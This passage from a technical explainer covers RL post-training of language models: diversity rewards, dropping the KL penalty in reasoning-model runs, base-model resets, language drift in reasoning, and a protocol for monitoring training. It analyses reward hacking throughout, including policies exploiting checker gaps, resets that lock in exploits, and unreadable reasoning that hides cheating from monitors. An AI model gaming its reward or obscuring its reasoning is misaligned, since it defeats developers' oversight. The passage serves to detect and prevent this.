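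The main MoDA model, trained for twice as long as the ablation runs, raised embedding distance from 0.132 to 0.482. DARLING reached 0.185 or 0.203, depending on its training prompts, and DivPO, which tunes on pairs that favour rare good answers, reached 0.274. The discriminator score, which wasn't in MoDA's reward, rose from 0.400 to 0.472. If the diversity-only run marks the top of each scale, MoDA achieved 41% of the possible gain in embedding distance but only 28% of the possible gain in discriminator score. Some of MoDA's improvement may therefore be specific to embedding distance, the measure it was trained on.

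The gate doesn't fully protect quality. With written reasoning switched on, MoDA raised embedding distance on NoveltyBench from 0.258 to 0.800, but the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39, and for another model, GLM-4-9B, it fell from 4.14 to 2.70. The researchers attribute part of the drop to the reward model behind the gate, which scores long answers higher and so led the policy to open with phrases such as "As a model...". Deleting these openings recovered about 0.6 of the lost 1.4 points. GLM-4-9B also mixed languages so often that the researchers increased the penalty for it.

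### Keeping a measure out of the reward

These experiments support keeping at least one diversity measure out of the reward, though none tested that rule directly. In Li and colleagues' first experiment, the 4-gram bonus scored nearly as well as DARLING on Distinct-4. But the count of distinct answers, which the 4-gram bonus didn't reward, showed that much of the new variety was only in the wording.

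The diversity measure kept out of the reward as a check should be of a different kind from the one in the reward. If a run rewards low self-BLEU, Distinct-n is a poor check because new wording improves both. Embedding distance or a count of distinct answers would be more useful. If the reward already includes embedding distance, a second embedding model may miss the same problems as the first. A program that identifies different correct solutions, like the verifier in ModeBench, is a stronger check where one exists.

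A separate diversity measure still can't replace a test of quality. In the MoDA experiments, the discriminator gave its highest scores to the runs whose answers were nearly all wrong, and only the accuracy tests revealed the problem. Accuracy looked normal when the role instructions were left out, so developers also need to run the quality test on outputs sampled the same way as those used to measure diversity.

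## Why do many reasoning-model runs drop the KL penalty, and what is watched instead?

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and many developers train them without a KL penalty. These developers expect training to move the model far from the base model, and they trust a program that checks answers more than they trust a reward model. Dropping the penalty also saves the computation needed to run the base model. To notice when a run goes wrong, they watch measurements such as entropy, output length and accuracy on held-out problems.

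In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics and raised its accuracy on the AIME 2024 exam from near zero to 50%. They argue that a KL penalty suits RLHF, which aims to align a model without changing it much, but is unnecessary for long reasoning, where the model's distribution can change a great deal. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO and set beta to zero. They explain that a reward model is accurate only near the outputs it learned from, whereas a rule-based checker has no such limit. They also say that dropping the penalty saves memory and computation and may improve results. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the open models discussed earlier, describes removing the penalty as common practice, says it leaves updates less restricted, and reports no over-optimisation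 or instability as a result.

These recipes still clip each update, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set factor in one step. In DAPO, the upper limit is a factor of 1.28. Clipping doesn't limit how far the model can move from the base model over many steps, because twenty increases of that size can make a token about 140 times as likely.

### How well the reasons hold up

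Whether a KL penalty prevents long reasoning depends on its coefficient, beta. Suppose a policy learns to write 5,000 tokens of reasoning and diverges from the base model by an average of 0.02 nats per token, or 100 nats per output. In DAPO, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. At a beta of 0.1, which Ziegler and colleagues used for one task, the penalty is 10 points, so the policy would score higher by staying identical to the base model and getting every answer wrong. At 0.001, the penalty is only 0.1 points. Allowing long reasoning is therefore a strong reason to drop the penalty at the coefficients used in early RLHF, but a weak one at the tiny coefficients that are now common.

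There is little direct evidence on the effect of dropping the penalty. Yu and colleagues added their techniques one at a time, raising accuracy from 30% to 50%, but they did not test removing the penalty as a separate step. Shah and colleagues found that a lower beta gave higher scores with both of their stable ways of applying the penalty. Their main experiments compared values from 0.05 to 1, so they show the drawbacks of a strong penalty more clearly than those of a very weak one.

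The argument about checkers is sound for some tasks. Yu and colleagues rewrote their problems so that every answer is an integer. For example, an answer of 11 − 2√6 became 11 + 2 + 6, or 19, which a program can hardly misread. Checkers make more mistakes on free-form answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) notes that rule-based checkers struggle when a correct answer uses a different unit. This error withholds reward from correct answers, so a policy can't exploit it the way it can exploit the gaps in unit tests described earlier.

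Practice doesn't follow this reasoning closely. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trained a model to check proofs without a KL penalty, although another language model supplied the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) kept a penalty, but its beta of 0.001 is too small to stop much hacking. Under the formula for the optimal policy, an exploit that the base model writes once in a million outputs will make up half the outputs if its reward is only 0.014 higher than that of the others, and fooling a checker usually raises the reward by 1. Lowering beta from 0.001 to zero therefore removes very little protection against an exploit that the policy has already found.

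Dropping the KL penalty saves a modest amount of memory. At two bytes per parameter, a frozen copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 GB, most of the memory on a large graphics processor. Training the policy with a standard optimiser takes roughly eight times as much. Developers who train only a small add-on to a frozen model can keep the penalty with almost no extra memory, because switching the add-on off recovers the base model without a second copy. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026), which tunes a model that handles images and text, trains such an add-on and keeps the penalty.

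### Keeping the penalty and resetting the base model

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, kept a very small KL penalty, with a beta of 0.0001, in a long training run at NVIDIA. They think the case for removing the penalty applies mainly to runs that start from pretrained models, whereas they started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already reason at length. Without a penalty or other safeguard, the entropy of the policy's outputs fell sharply early in training. The team used both the small penalty and DAPO's looser upper clipping limit, each of which reduced the fall.

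A KL penalty can also stabilize training on outputs from older copies of the policy. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way on number puzzles, with a beta of 0.005. Both of their stable penalties prevented the instability they saw without one. Whether to keep the penalty may depend more on the starting model and the training system than on whether the reward is verifiable.

The NVIDIA team periodically replaced the base model with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimiser. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the same technique in a recipe called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). According to the survey, training with a fixed base model stalls after a few hundred steps because the KL term grows until it dominates the objective.

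This explanation is plausible for larger coefficients but less obvious at 0.0001. The survey gives the penalty's contribution to the update for each sampled token as:

$$\beta\,(r_t - 1), \qquad r_t = \frac{b(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

For a token that the policy has made more likely, this lies between 0 and −0.0001, while the reward's contribution is typically around 1 in size. The two are similar only if the base model gives the token about 10,000 times the policy's probability. These small contributions may still add up, because positive and negative rewards partly cancel. Restarting the optimiser could also have helped. When the team first reset the run, after its programming scores had dropped, they changed only the base model and the optimiser, but they changed both at once, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

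Besides returning the KL reading to zero, as described earlier, a reset weakens the penalty relative to the original model. If a run reaches its best policy, that policy is proportional to $b\,e^{r/\beta}$. Using it as the new base model and training to the optimum again gives $b\,e^{2r/\beta}$, and after $m$ stages:

$$\pi_m(y \mid x) \;\propto\; b(y \mid x)\, e^{\,m\, r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the best policy for a single run with a beta of $\beta/m$. Four stages with a beta of 0.1 are therefore equivalent to one with a beta of 0.025, and the reward lead that raises an exploit from one in a million outputs to half of them falls from 1.38 to 0.35. Real stages rarely reach their optimum, but the effect is in the same direction.

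The NVIDIA team reset the base model especially after KL spikes or falls in validation scores, which adds a further risk. If an exploit caused the spike, the reset would build the exploit into the new base model, and the penalty would then work against removing it. Reading samples before a reset would reduce this risk.

### Drift in the language of reasoning

A checker that looks only at the final answer does not directly reward readable reasoning. Sullivan and Koller (2026) study the resulting language drift in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. One of their models solved a problem about grooming a dog but confused the price of the grooming with the price of the dog. They also reprint fragments of GPT-5's reasoning, such as "Ear illusions", that mean nothing to a human reader. Such drift matters for reward hacking because developers often catch cheating by reading a model's reasoning.

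Sullivan and Koller define language drift as a forward KL from human language, $P$, to the policy, averaged over prompts:

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\text{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Each output here consists of the reasoning and the answer. Nobody can compute this number, because nobody has the full distribution of human language. It also differs from the KL in a training log, which is the reverse KL of the policy from the base model.

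In their first theorem, they prove that training for correct answers permits unlimited language drift. They model a run as any series of checkpoints whose expected reward never falls, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and no KL penalty. The proof mixes the starting model with a policy that always writes the least human-like reasoning possible and then gives the best answer. As this policy's share grows, the reward never drops below its starting value, but the drift grows without limit. In a second theorem, they show that drift under supervised tuning has a finite limit, because the model must keep fitting a fixed set of examples that include the reasoning.

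The proofs make the mild assumptions that vocabularies and output lengths are finite, and that human language and every model give each possible output some probability. The result depends more on the definition of a run, which includes series of checkpoints that no real training method would produce. The theorem shows that the reward alone doesn't prevent drift, but Sullivan and Koller accept that it doesn't show that drift will happen.

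### When drift appeared in experiments

To test when training makes a model drift, researchers trained three small pretrained models on school mathematics (GSM8K) with either supervised tuning or DAPO, and did five runs of each. They expected drift when a model had to discover new behaviour, and little drift when training only brought out what it could already do.

They measured drift indirectly. A program cut each piece of reasoning at ten points, and three other models tried to guess the final answer from each part without seeing the problem. Easier guesses meant more readable reasoning. The last column gives the area between the two readability curves, where a negative number means that reward training produced less readable reasoning than supervised tuning:

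| Model | Accuracy before training | After reward training | After supervised tuning | Difference in readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 |

The accuracy before training counts a response as correct if its first or last answer is right, because the pretrained models often kept going after answering and invented new problems. Qwen could already solve most problems and mainly had to learn to stop. Sullivan and Koller found similar differences when they compared checkpoints with similar accuracy, so accuracy alone doesn't explain them.

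They also asked models from different runs to read one another's reasoning. Llama and Gemma models did this worse after reward training than after supervised tuning, which suggests that each run changed the reasoning in a different way. A second model trained on the same tasks might therefore be a poor monitor.

The results fit the hypothesis, but they cover only three models, and Qwen differs from the other two in more than its starting accuracy. Supervised tuning also used solutions in a familiar style, which may have been easier for the reader models to follow. None of the comparisons includes a run with a KL penalty, so the experiments can't show whether one would have helped.

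### Does limiting drift limit reward?

The third theorem states that for any limit on language drift, some policy beyond the limit earns a higher expected reward. This shows less about readability than the theorem's summary suggests, because the proof depends on the answers. The policy with the highest reward always gives the most likely correct answer, so every other answer has zero probability. People sometimes give other answers, and forward KL is infinite when the policy never produces something that people do.

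This can happen even when the reasoning is perfectly readable. Suppose people solve a problem correctly 60% of the time, and a policy writes the same solutions in the same proportions, except that it gives the wrong ones less often. By the formula for two groups of outputs, its language drift is 1.2 nats when it is right 99% of the time, 3.0 nats at 99.99% and 4.9 nats at 99.9999%. The drift grows without limit as its accuracy approaches 100%.

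Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. But they argue that on problems people can't solve, a policy that kept human-like reasoning would have to attach correct answers to incorrect reasoning, which would change what the words mean. However, the policy could also write sound reasoning that people rarely produce, which Sullivan and Koller's assumptions allow. They haven't yet tested the third theorem experimentally, and they don't know how much a practical limit on drift would reduce reward.

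The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty suggests that the performance lost by keeping the base model's language depends on the task. Among equally rewarded answers, that policy keeps the base model's style of reasoning. If the base model solves a problem 5% of the time, the best policy at a beta of 0.1 solves it 99.9% of the time, so keeping the language barely lowers performance. If the base model solves it once in a billion attempts, the same penalty leaves the success rate at 0.002%. Keeping the language then conflicts with solving the problem, and this happens on the new tasks where Sullivan and Koller expect drift. They also cite DeepSeek's experience with R1-Zero, whose reasoning mixed English and Chinese. A reward for sticking to one language made the reasoning more readable but lowered performance.

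### What developers watch instead

Developers can log KL without penalising it, as in Lambert's OLMo run. They need to run the base model only on a small sample at occasional checkpoints, which avoids most of the extra compute.

*Entropy* measures how spread out the policy's choices are. For one token position, with $v$ running over the vocabulary, it is:

$$H = -\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \ln \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

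If a policy gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its entropy is 0.90 nats. If the probabilities shift to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy falls to 0.11 nats. Calculating entropy doesn't require the base model. In Yu and colleagues' early runs, entropy fell quickly and some groups of sampled answers became nearly identical. Very high entropy often came with gibberish and repetition, and Yu and colleagues got the best results when entropy rose slowly. In *Scaling Up RL*, however, a tighter lower clipping limit raised entropy without improving learning.

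Entropy and KL are more informative together, because KL can rise either when the policy becomes more concentrated or when its text becomes less likely under the base model. If a whole output's KL rises by 5 nats while its entropy falls by 5, the policy has become more concentrated, but its text is as likely under the base model as before. If KL rises by 5 and entropy stays the same, the text has become less likely under the base model.

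*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. Suppose one policy always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but their pass@8 scores are 50% and 99.6%. A rising pass@1 with a falling pass@8 therefore suggests that the policy is losing approaches that sometimes worked. Liu, Chen and colleagues use pass@8 before training to check that a model finds enough correct answers to learn from. The measure is misleading when correct answers are easy to guess. Random guessing on four-option questions gives a pass@8 of 90%.

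Output length often reveals a fault early. In the NVIDIA run, it jumped when the model began to repeat its answers and fail to stop, and the team responded by penalising unfinished outputs. Yu and colleagues interpret length together with validation accuracy, because growth can also come from useful reasoning. The training formula can also increase length. Liu and colleagues explain that standard GRPO divides each output's update by its length. A wrong answer with an adjustment of −1 is penalised by 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but by only 0.001 if it has 1,000, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Dr. GRPO removes this division.

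Held-out tests remain necessary even with a checker. Yu and colleagues found that the final training reward often had little correlation with validation accuracy. Partial credit widens the gap between the two. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) rewards programs that compile even if they fail verification, and cautions that its reward curves don't measure verified correctness alone. For open-ended tasks, the held-out test has to be a judgement by people or by a model that isn't used in the reward.

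### A monitoring protocol

The following protocol combines these signals with the three metrics. No study cited here has tested the whole protocol, so each step is listed with its support.

1. *Fix the prompts and sampling settings.* Choose about 200 prompts, some from the training tasks and some from ordinary use, and draw 16 outputs per prompt at every checkpoint. Keep the temperature, length limit and tokeniser the same. The evidence for this, given earlier, is strong. The numbers 200 and 16 are convention.

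2. *Measure the noise before training.* Sample the base model twenty times on the full set and record the average and standard deviation of each metric. Flag a later reading if it is more than three standard deviations from the average. If the noise is roughly normal, this flags about one ordinary reading in a hundred, whereas with only five baseline samples it would flag about one in twenty. The calculation is standard statistics, but the threshold is convention, as is waiting for two flagged checkpoints in a row before acting.

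3. *Keep the original base model.* Measure KL from it throughout the run, as well as from any newer base model after a reset. This follows from the mathematics. Checking every 100 steps or so is convention.

4. *Compare outputs of similar length.* Group outputs by length before comparing Distinct-n, and check the ends of long outputs separately for loops. Measurements on news articles and summaries support the first part, and the NVIDIA run supports the second. The boundaries between groups are arbitrary.

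5. *Plot the results for each prompt.* If self-BLEU rises from 0.30 to 1.0 on 20 of 200 prompts, the average rises only to 0.37. Abahana's finding that averages hid hacking on individual prompts also supports this step. Looking first at the worst tenth of prompts is convention.

6. *Read samples when signals disagree.* Examples are a rising reward with flat held-out accuracy, or a rising KL with no gain on any test. Read the outputs whose reward rose most, those with the highest KL and a random selection, preferably without knowing which checkpoint wrote them. The "invisible" questions and the goblins show that reading can find what a score can't name. How many outputs to read, and hiding the checkpoint, are matters of convention.

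7. *Count what the reading finds.* If several answers share an odd phrase or a trick for passing tests, search for it in the stored outputs from every earlier checkpoint. OpenAI's goblin investigation and the arithmetic on rare traits support this step. For a rare phrase, 3,200 outputs per checkpoint are too few, so the search should also cover the training outputs.
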